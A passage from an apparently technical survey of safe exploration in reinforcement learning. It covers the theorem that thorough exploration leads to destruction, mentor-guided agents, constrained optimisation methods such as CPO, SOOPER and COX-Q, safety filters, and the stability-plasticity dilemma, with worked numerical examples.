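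These penalties shape the agent's final policy but do not make its training safe. Turner and colleagues' agents acted at random for their first 4,000 episodes, and Krakovna and colleagues' agents also started with entirely random actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's weight during operation and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit is useful when people can repair the mistakes, but it is inadequate when a single undesirable outcome would mean losing the agent.

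*SIGMA* (2026) includes a written specification under which a language model should be similarly cautious, accepting a worse expected outcome in return for less variance when consequences may be irreversible. Variance is an imperfect guide here, because deleting the only copy of a file has a completely predictable result and so adds no variance, yet nobody can undo it. Under the specification, the model should also avoid irreversible actions as such, which covers this case.

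### A theorem about thorough exploration

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent that explores enough to master any world it might be in will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their argument has five steps:

1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy $\pi$ approaches the best possible value with probability 1, given its history $h_t$ so far: $V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0$.
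2. The real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever.
3. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If a situation recurs forever, the agent carries out every plan of limited length in it infinitely often.
4. If some plan in that situation always has at least a fixed chance of causing an event, the event will eventually happen.
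5. So, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes *inaccessible*, which means that such opportunities stop recurring.

The third step is the main part of the argument. Suppose a robot has pressed a red button 1,000 times and got a shock each time. A computer could simulate a world that has been identical so far but in which the next press brings the maximum reward forever. If the robot never presses the button again, it behaves the same way in both worlds and always falls short of the best possible value in the second. Since it must be asymptotically optimal in that world too, it cannot permanently stop after 1,000 presses or any other number. The no-heaven assumption is necessary because a robot that already received nearly the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button.

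The fourth step holds because a fixed risk adds up over repeated attempts, as it did for the robot on its ledge. The theorem also applies to harm to others, because the event can be anything. A similar result holds for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

An agent stuck in a trap still meets this standard, because the standard compares the value of the agent's policy with that of the best policy from its present position. Suppose the best policy for a working robot has a value of 0.9 and the robot's own policy has a value of 0.8. If the robot falls and can no longer earn any reward, both values drop to 0, so the robot counts as optimal. A stricter measure, *regret*, compares what the agent earns with what the best policy would have earned from the start, so it includes the reward lost because of the fall. But no agent can guarantee low regret in both of Kosoy's worlds without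 outside information.

### Do the premises hold?

The theorem applies only to agents that rule out nothing a computer could simulate, so a designer could avoid it by ruling out absurd worlds like the one with the miraculous button. That doesn't remove the danger, however. Kosoy points out that standard algorithms built to learn a broad enough class of environments also eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random.

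The no-heaven assumption seems realistic, since designers would have to arrange nearly the maximum reward forever to make it false. An agent that recognized such an arrangement could stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. Cohen and colleagues also note that the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even where a heaven exists.

An event counts as accessible only if there is a fixed minimum chance of causing it at each recurring opportunity, so an event can be possible and still count as *inaccessible*. For example, an agent that faces a risk of destruction of 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on has a 50% chance of surviving forever. Its destruction counts as inaccessible, although it can still act freely. Designers can also remove dangers on purpose. Cohen and colleagues regard an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated,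 because almost any real freedom of action includes that ability, but they accept that a chess program loses nothing this way. They compare the designer's task to that of a parent, who may let a child break an arm but not her neck while she learns to judge other dangers. The theorem also sets no deadline, so an agent with a limited working life might be retired before anything goes wrong.

Designers may not need asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that maximizes its expected reward under its current beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though the agent initially thinks there is an even chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth 0.59 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step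 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Trying again is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never explores again, even if the action would start giving 1 at step 150.

Missing an opportunity of this kind is usually acceptable when the experiment could be fatal. But an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality is not automatically safe. It will still take a fatal action if it wrongly believes that the action is harmless and yields high reward.

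### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called *Mentee*, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best under its beliefs. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy by watching the mentor. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

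Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

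The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) is also cautious when it acts alone. It ranks its possible models of the world by probability, keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share $\beta$ of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose it considers opening an unfamiliar valve, which would give 0.9 under a model with 70% probability, 0.8 under one with 20%, and 0 under one with 8%. Leaving the valve shut gives 0.5 under all of them. With $\beta = 0.85$, the first two models are enough, so the worst case for opening the valve is 0.8 and the agent opens it. With $\beta = 0.95$, it must include the third model, so the worst case falls to 0 and the agent leaves the valve shut. Such an agent would hardly explore by itself. It defers to the mentor when, under a guess drawn from its beliefs,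 the mentor would do clearly better than the agent's own worst case.

Kosoy's agent learns from its advisor which actions are safe. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take in a given state is safe there. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In the example with two worlds, the hypotheses differ on whether the advisor would take *a* or *b*. The agent delegates once, sees which action the advisor takes, and can then act alone. It also drops hypotheses that become very improbable, which leaves a small risk of dropping the true one.

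### Asking in unfamiliar states

Most agents hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice, so a finite list of states is unrealistic for them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore allows infinitely many states. It scores the agent by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, the product of its chances at each step.

They first proved that having a mentor is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Suppose an agent meets a million situations, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds, and each kind has its own right action. If it asks 1,000 questions, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds. If half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong action carries a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average,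 its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar states, which Plaut, Zhu and Russell call *local generalization*:

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how fast advice from state $s'$ can go wrong as the agent moves away from $s'$. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, which keeps mistakes rare. It asks the mentor for advice occasionally at random, and also whenever the current state is too far from every state in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Asking in these unfamiliar states keeps each mistake small.

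In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward when actions are irreversible and resets are impossible, a problem the 2024 paper had left open. The agent never observes how close it came to catastrophe, so its behaviour cannot depend on how catastrophe is defined. It must therefore do nearly as well as the mentor under every definition that fits the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues proved that any algorithm that does this also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

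The four approaches require different things of the helper and guarantee different things in return.

| Approach | Assumptions about the helper | Long-run guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee | uses a policy the agent considers possible; people must trust it to explore safely | at least the helper's value from the agent's present position |
| Pessimistic agent | uses a policy the agent considers possible | the same, and probably never the first to cause an event of a chosen class |
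| Delegative agent | never enters a trap; has at least a small fixed chance of taking a best action | close to the best possible reward from the start |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | fixed policy from a known, learnable class; advice carries over to similar states | close to the helper's reward from the start |

In all four, the share of steps on which the agent needs help falls towards zero.

Mentee's guarantee compares it with the mentor starting from Mentee's current state. Mentee therefore still meets the guarantee if it falls into a trap while acting alone, because the mentor could do no better from inside the trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee is safe only in its exploration. The delegative agent and the agent that asks in unfamiliar states have stronger guarantees, because falling into a trap counts against them.

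The pessimistic agent's guarantee about unprecedented events doesn't require designers to list the disasters they fear. If no reactor has ever melted down during the agent's life, and a meltdown belongs to the chosen class of events, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause the first one. But the mentor still could, and after that the guarantee no longer covers meltdowns. The guarantee also applies to good events, so it can keep the agent from achieving something useful for the first time. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the exact agent would take too much computation to build.

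A mentor can protect an agent from dangers the mentor doesn't recognize. Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor may never carry out some long and dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. This protects an agent that learns from what the mentor does, whereas a supervisor who only vetoes actions might fail to block the sequence. The protection ends when the agent starts acting on its own.

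The number of questions can also be large. With Kosoy's method, making the agent's planning horizon 100 times longer raises the limit on delegations only about threefold, but the method needs a finite list of worlds that includes the real one. For the 2025 method, the number of questions over $T$ steps grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

where $n$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps if $n = 1$, and about 530,000 if $n = 10$. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so the agent would need a much shorter description of what it sees.

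That description must also distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually mean similar risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description based on size alone would mislead the agent. At the ledge, a step forward can likewise be safe in one position and fatal 10 centimetres further on. An agent that records only its position must therefore treat even very close positions as unfamiliar and ask about them.

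Matching a mentor is worthwhile only if the mentor is safe. Plaut and colleagues think that every high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better not to use an agent there.

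## Safe exploration under explicit constraints

Many agents have no mentor to ask, so their designers write the limits down as numbers. They count harm separately from reward, as a *cost*, and set a budget for it. A delivery robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it bumps into something, and have a budget of 10 bumps a day. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds such a budget to the usual model:

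$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and expected total cost of the policy $\pi$, and $d$ is the budget. With a budget, the designer only has to decide how many bumps are acceptable and doesn't have to decide how many points of reward a bump is worth, as they would with a fixed penalty.

### Finding the price of a bump

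The *Lagrange-multiplier method* turns the budget back into a penalty, but an algorithm sets the size of the penalty. The agent maximizes $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by $\eta$.

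Suppose the robot can use a busy corridor, which earns 50 points a day with 16 bumps, or a quiet one, which earns 46 points with 9 bumps. The penalty per bump, $\lambda$, starts at 0.5, and $\eta$ is 0.05. Leaving out the constant $\lambda d$, the busy corridor scores $50-0.5\times16=42$ and the quiet one 41.5, so the robot takes the busy one. It goes 6 bumps over its budget of 10, and the penalty rises to $0.5+0.05\times6=0.8$. Now the busy corridor scores 37.2 and the quiet one 38.8, so the robot switches to the quiet one.

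The quiet corridor is one bump under budget, so the penalty per bump then falls by 0.05 a round. At 0.55, the busy corridor becomes the better choice again. From then on, the robot spends one round in seven there and averages exactly 10 bumps a round. This meets the budget on average, but every seventh policy exceeds it by 6. PID Lagrangian, a variant from 2020, adjusts the penalty in a way that dampens these swings.

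### What an average hides

Suppose a reckless policy does no damage in 99% of runs and 100 units of damage in the other 1%, while a steady policy does exactly 1 unit in every run. Both average 1 unit, so both meet a limit of 1 on average damage. If 1 unit is a scratch and 100 units is a wrecked robot, the reckless policy wrecks about ten robots in 1,000 runs. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, would separate the two, because the reckless policy averages 10 units in its worst tenth of runs and the steady one still averages 1.

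A stricter limit applies at every step:

$$g(s_t)\ge h\quad\text{for all } t$$

The function $g$ measures how safe a state is, for example by its distance from a ledge, and $h$ is the lowest acceptable value. Every step must meet this threshold, so good steps cannot make up for a bad one. An average budget is reasonable for wear on a motor, where small amounts of damage add up, but it makes little sense for falls from a ledge.

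The limit also has to cover every policy used during training. A robot that falls in half of its first 1,000 runs and never again has a safe final policy, but it has not explored safely. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, also rule out stopping a run just before something goes wrong, which would be impossible for a car learning on a motorway because the traffic around it keeps moving.

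### Constrained policy updates

The Lagrange-multiplier method raises the price only after a policy has broken the budget. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep each new policy within it:

1. The agent runs its present policy and records the rewards and costs.
2. Two neural networks, called *critics*, learn to estimate the future reward and the future cost.
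3. From these estimates, the algorithm predicts how a small change to the policy would alter both totals.
4. It makes the change that promises the most reward, provided that the predicted cost is within budget and the KL divergence between the old and new policies stays below a limit $\delta$.
5. If the present policy is already over budget, the algorithm reduces the cost first.

The limit on KL divergence matters because the predictions are reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the data. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy can exceed the budget by at most

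$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this comes to 140, which is little comfort if the budget is 10.

The proof also assumes that the critics are accurate. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared the cost estimates in CPO and PID Lagrangian with true costs averaged over 1,000 runs, and found the estimates consistently too low. This happens because an agent trying to reduce costs picks the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and those estimates are often too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower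 estimate is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9.

Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of unsafe states the agent has been in and adds an *intrinsic cost* to states that resemble them:

$$c^{\text{int}}=\sqrt{\sum_i K(s,s_i)}$$

$K$ is close to 1 if $s$ is nearly the same as the remembered state $s_i$, and close to 0 if the two are very different. The penalty works like a count-based bonus in reverse, since it grows with each bad experience and drives the agent away from similar states. Gao and colleagues report far fewer violations at similar returns. But the agent must enter unsafe states before it can remember them, and Lipton's fear signal had the same problem.

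### Growing a safe set

*SafeOpt*, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only what it can first certify as safe. It was designed for choosing settings, such as the gains of a controller, and it can jump from one certified setting to any other. A moving agent also needs a safe path to each new state and back again. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use this procedure:

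1. The designer supplies a few states known to be safe, and a number $L$, the most that safety can change per metre.
2. The agent measures the safety of its present state $s$ and computes a lower bound $l(s)$ that holds with high confidence.
3. It certifies every state $s'$ for which $l(s)-L\lVert s-s'\rVert\ge h$, as long as it can get there and back through safe states.
4. It travels to the most uncertain state at the border of the safe set, measures again, and repeats the process.

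Suppose a rover drives down a slope that gets steadily steeper, and can stop at every whole metre. Its stability margin must stay at or above 0, and $L$ is 2 per metre.

| Where the rover measures | Margin | Lower bound | Safe for another | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 5.0 ± 1 | 4.0 | 2 m | 1 m and 2 m |
| 2 m | 4.0 ± 1 | 3.0 | 1.5 m | 3 m |
| 3 m | 2.6 ± 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 m | none |
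| 3 m, after four measurements | 2.6 ± 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.05 m | 4 m |
| 4 m, after four measurements | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 m | none |

The rover stops at 4 metres because even an exact reading of 1.2 would certify only another 0.6 metres. Stopping there is right if the true margin at 5 metres is −0.5.

The result depends heavily on $L$. With $L=1$, the measurement at 2 metres would certify everything up to 5 metres as safe, and the rover would tip over. With $L=4$, the rover would never get past 2 metres, because the lower bound there always falls just short of the required 4.

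Murali and colleagues tested their method on a map of Martian terrain, where slopes of more than 29 degrees counted as unsafe. They compared it with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method that uses *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that estimate an unknown function and the uncertainty at each point. The computing time of these models grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while the new method updates its estimates in constant time. The new method finished exploring in 0.8 seconds, compared with 10.7 for SNO-MDP, and its final policy earned a mean reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57. It had no violations, and SNO-MDP had one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified safe states for the new method and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct safe cells.

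Yang and colleagues argue that a safe set cannot expand beyond what the present model allows unless data from inside the set improve the model's predictions outside it, which requires an assumption of continuity such as a known $L$. They describe the end point as an equilibrium, in which the safe set is as large as the model permits and no further data from within the set could improve the model. In classic control tasks, their algorithm reached this equilibrium within a few rounds and without violations. But an agent that explores this way will never discover a second safe region separated from the first by unsafe states, however rewarding that region might be.

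### Correcting unsafe actions

A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shields that came up in connection with changing friction are filters of this type. Many filters use a *control barrier function* $b(s)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one, $a_\pi$, that does not approach the boundary too fast:

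$$\min_a \lVert a-a_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b\ge-\alpha\, b$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes. Suppose $b$ is a robot's distance from a ledge in metres, and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. At 2 metres from the edge, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre, at up to half a metre per second. At the edge it may not move closer at all. If the policy proposes 1 metre per second at half a metre, the filter halves the speed. A robot with such a filter can explore at random and still keep away from the drop, provided that $b$ is right about where the ledge is.

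The drawback, according to Yang and colleagues, is that designers usually make these constraints too strict, which leaves the agent little room to explore.

ATACOM, a method from 2021, changes the actions the agent can choose from, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can do the rest. The designer writes each limit as $k(s)\le0$ and adds a *slack variable* $\mu$, the margin that is left, so that $k(s)+\mu=0$. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy this equation form a surface. At each step, ATACOM then does the following:

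1. It measures the slack.
2. It cancels any drift, such as momentum, that would carry the system past a limit.
3. It turns the agent's chosen action into a movement along the surface. The less slack there is, the smaller the movement towards the limit.
4. If an error has pushed the system off the surface, it steers the system back.

In the original version, step 3 also shrinks movements away from the limit, so a robot close to a ledge is slow to back off. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) shrink only movements toward it. They tested this in simulation on a robot arm that plays air hockey, a simpler flat version of the arm, and a drone that follows a moving target around a pillar, with 15 training runs for each method. The new version learned faster than the original in all three tasks. Its violations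 were close to zero, though sometimes slightly more frequent than the original's at the start of training. In two of the settings, an agent without constraints still broke the limits after training, because doing so improved its score.

A few small violations remained when the robot arm moved fast. The filter's model of the arm left out the motors' torque and the low-level controller, so the arm did not move exactly as predicted.

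### Optimism with a fallback

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a policy that is safe but mediocre, which can come from a simulator or from recorded data. Their method, SOOPER, uses this policy as a fallback. It also learns a model of the world that includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. Before each action, it checks whether

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

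where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far in this run, and $\bar Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback. The estimate is pessimistic because it includes an extra charge wherever the model is uncertain. If the total is within budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and there is no discounting. The proposed action, followed by the fallback, would add 5 for a total of 9, so the agent goes ahead. The action adds 1, which brings the cost so far to 5, and the fallback would add another 4. The agent then proposes a shortcut between two obstacles, which the model estimates would add 6 for a total of 11. This exceeds the budget, so the fallback takes over and the expected total stays at 9. The agent approves an action only if following it with the fallback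 would keep the expected total within the budget.

The optimistic part of SOOPER takes place between runs, when the agent practises inside the learned model, where accidents do no harm. The agent gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain. A practice run ends as soon as the check would trigger the fallback, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from that point. This gives the agent a reason to find routes that earn more without triggering the fallback. As real data reduce the uncertainty, the check allows more actions. Murali and colleagues' agent, by contrast, finishes exploring before it starts to pursue reward.

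Wendl and colleagues proved two results, both of which hold with a high probability chosen in advance. Every policy used during training stays within the budget. And the total reward lost over $N$ runs, compared with always using the best safe policy, grows at most as

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how hard the world is to learn. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough to ignore, 100 times as many runs lose only ten times as much reward, so the average loss per run falls to a tenth.

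Of four methods tested on five simulated tasks, including a walking robot and a race car, only SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training in every task. When another method also stayed within budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The researchers then used SOOPER to train a real remote-controlled car, which made 60 decisions a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. By the end of training, the car earned roughly twice as much reward as the fallback, and it stayed within the budget throughout all five runs.

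The quality of the fallback also affects how fast the agent learns. In another test, the robot had to find a smaller goal than the one its earlier policy had been trained on. A fallback that only braked kept the robot within budget, but the robot learned more slowly than it did with the earlier policy as its fallback. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task in 200 runs.

These results describe average costs, which the researchers usually calculated over 128 runs in simulation. An average could hide one serious crash among many clean runs. They list limits on particular states as future work.

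### Checking several possible worlds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that added penalties for uncertainty, such as SOOPER's, can make an agent too conservative. Its method, SBSRL, samples several possible models of the world and accepts a policy only if it meets the budget in every one of them. The agent must also choose a policy from which it expects to learn at least a minimum amount. This requirement takes the place of an exploration bonus, and it changes the agent's behaviour only when the most rewarding policy would teach it less than that minimum.

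The safety proof needs at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. For this to happen with probability $1-\delta$, the number of samples $M$ must satisfy

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^2/2+\phi)}\big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of variables in the state, $B$ limits how far the truth can be from the designer's first guess, and $\phi$ increases as the required match gets closer. With $n=4$, $B=2$, $\phi=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 490,000 samples. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in simulation and five on a real car.

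The small samples still worked well. In two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers tried three ways of drawing 30 samples. Final returns were similar, between −185 and −196 for the pendulum and about −275 for the cart. Only one of the three ways ever broke a limit, by about 0.03 on a limit of 1.5. A version that checked only the average model broke the limits in both tasks. On the same type of car as SOOPER's, SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget over 75 runs. The budget was 15 units of energy lost in collisions, which allowed light contact with the tyres. The average-model version lost more energy in collisions than SBSRL did.

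### Exploring when the budget is already broken

The standard tests in this field go back to *Safety Gym*, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019. Simulated robots have to reach goals in an area with fragile vases and hazard zones, and hitting a vase or entering a zone counts as a safety violation. In 2024 *OmniSafe* compared many methods on tasks of this kind. *Off-policy* methods, which reuse old experience and so need less new data, had difficulty keeping violations within the allowed limit both during and after training.

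Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, propose COX-Q, which aims to keep exploration within a cost budget. The agent explores by shifting its usual action towards one that might earn more reward. If the predicted cost is already over budget, COX-Q changes the direction of the shift so that the shift is expected to improve the reward without raising the cost. COX-Q also limits the size of the shift. For example, if the predicted cost is 4, the budget is 5 and a full shift would add 2, the agent makes half the shift.

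In a test where four simulated robots had to move fast but were allowed to exceed a speed limit for only 5 steps in 1,000, COX-Q kept violations near or below the allowed level for most of training. In Safety Gym tasks, it exceeded the allowed level early on because its critics underestimated violations, and its exploration rule made hardly any difference.

The hardest test was simulated driving in three situations: overtaking, an intersection, and a T-junction, the last two without traffic lights. The table shows the summed results for all three. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road, and a timeout means the car did not reach its goal within a minute.

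| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Timeouts in test drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian (on-policy) | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

COX-Q had the fewest collisions after training, but CAL had fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training in all three situations. ORAC had almost as few collisions as COX-Q after training, but it often avoided them by waiting, especially when it was supposed to overtake. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per situation, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

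None of the methods met the safety limit in the overtaking test. Each unsafe event counted as 10, and the limit was an average of 0.01 per drive, which allows about one unsafe event in 1,000 drives, ignoring discounting. COX-Q's final policies had 7 per 1,000 at the intersection, about 10 at the T-junction and about 51 when overtaking. The researchers set the limit so low that the car would always exceed it, because they wanted to test how COX-Q explores in that situation. Overtaking was especially hard because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling. Even so, the results show that a method can improve considerably on its competitors and still not make a car safe enough to learn on a real road.

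### What the guarantees take for granted

Every method here needs a cost signal that registers the harm. In Safety Gym, the simulator reports each broken vase. For the real cars, the researchers calculated the cost from motion-capture measurements. A household robot has no motion-capture system, and if its cost counts only collisions, it can frighten a child or block a fire exit without using any of its budget. SOOPER's proof can allow for a cost function that the agent has to learn, but the agent still needs to observe costs to learn it.

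Methods designed to be safe from the first step also need a safe starting point. Vignola and colleagues call the problem ill-posed without prior knowledge, for much the same reason that no agent can be safe in both of Kosoy's two worlds. Safe-set methods start from known safe states, and SOOPER starts from a safe policy. For the car experiment with SBSRL, the researchers first recorded 25,000 steps of real driving using a safe but slow policy. If the starting policy comes from a simulator instead, the designer must know how wrong the simulator could be.

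The most technical assumption is that the true world belongs to the class of worlds the method considers. SafeOpt and many of its successors need to know in advance an upper limit on the unknown function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of complexity that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler and colleagues identified this requirement as a central obstacle to using such algorithms in practice, because engineers have no good way of knowing the limit. They also found that implementations usually replace the theoretical confidence bounds with rules of thumb, which invalidates the safety guarantee even if the limit is right.

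They offered two remedies. One is a version of SafeOpt that uses proper confidence bounds, and the other relies on $L$ and a limit on measurement noise instead of the RKHS norm. Murali and colleagues take a similar approach and argue that $L$ is easier to estimate from data. *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), by Tokmak and colleagues, keeps the norm but estimates it from data, with a statistical guarantee.

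Replacing the norm with $L$ makes the assumption easier to understand, but it is still an assumption. The rover on the slope could not safely have estimated $L$ from its own measurements, because the margin fell by only 0.5 per metre between 0 and 2 metres and more steeply beyond that. Any estimate from inside the safe set needs a further assumption about the ground outside it.

The versions that handle complicated tasks depart further from the theory. In their experiments on real cars, SOOPER and SBSRL both use groups of neural networks and treat disagreement between the networks as a measure of uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems do not apply to their neural version. The networks could all make the same error in a situation missing from their training data, and their disagreement would then understate the uncertainty. SOOPER did remain safe in simulation when the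 researchers added random errors of up to a quarter of the maximum control input, which its theory does not cover. This is encouraging, but the errors were present throughout training, so the experiment did not test a sudden change, after which even a correct guarantee can stop holding.

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantees allow a small chance of failure. Murali and colleagues set it at 5% in their experiments, so one rover in twenty could enter an unsafe state at some point. A designer can choose a smaller number, but the agent then needs more measurements before it can certify anything. SOOPER and SBSRL also learn in episodes, with a reset after each, and both papers leave learning without resets as an open problem.

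## Stability and plasticity in the learner itself

A robot's safety depends largely on what it has learned, such as how hard to brake near a ledge. That knowledge is stored in the *weights* of its neural networks, the adjustable numbers that further learning also changes. The robot may unlearn how to brake if the weights change too easily, but it cannot learn to brake on a new surface if they hardly change.

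Researchers call this the *stability-plasticity dilemma*. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, trace the trade-off to Stephen Grossberg's 1982 work. Later in the 1980s, he and Gail Carpenter developed the idea in their work on neural networks that sort patterns into categories. Such a network has to learn new patterns without disrupting the categories it already uses.

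*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) defines two opposite ways an agent can fail. *Catastrophic forgetting* happens when new learning damages a useful ability the agent acquired earlier. *Loss of plasticity* happens when the effects of earlier learning build up until the agent can hardly learn anything new.

An agent that stops learning won't forget, but it becomes immutable rather than stable. For example, a robot that keeps its old distance from a ledge after somebody has mopped the floor has forgotten nothing, but it is no longer safe. Meinert and colleagues therefore judge a change by whether it harms abilities the agent still needs or may need again, not by how much it overwrites. An agent can also look stable by replaying all its past experience or keeping a separate model for every task, but then its storage or computation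 keeps growing. A drop in performance isn't always forgetting, since an agent may still have the right policy for a task but fail to recognize the task.

### Losing a skill and getting it back

Suppose a robot brakes with a force of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are sensor readings and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are its weights. On flat ground, both readings are 1 and the right force is 2. The robot has learned weights of 1 and 1, which produce that force. On a ramp, the readings are 1 and 0 and the right force is 3.

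If the robot now trains only on the ramp, $w_1$ rises to 3. The other weight stays at 1, because it has no effect on the ramp. Back on the flat, the robot brakes with a force of 4, twice what it should. It has forgotten how to brake on the flat even though it could have kept both skills, since weights of 3 and −1 give the right force on either surface.

Suppose instead that every update uses both surfaces and reduces the sum of their squared errors (with a step size of 0.25).

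| Updates | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Force on the flat (should be 2) | Force on the ramp (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.83 | −0.72 | 2.11 | 2.83 |
| 20 | 2.98 | −0.97 | 2.01 | 2.98 |

The robot still loses its braking on the flat for a while. At the first update it has no error to correct on the flat, so only the ramp affects the weights. De Lange and colleagues call this temporary loss the *stability gap*. They found it in image classifiers that learned 100 categories in 20 batches of five while practising on a small store of old examples. At the end of training, accuracy averaged 33% over all the batches. But tests after every update showed that the lowest accuracy reached on each earlier batch averaged just 0.5%. Researchers had usually tested only at the end of each batch, so they had missed these drops.

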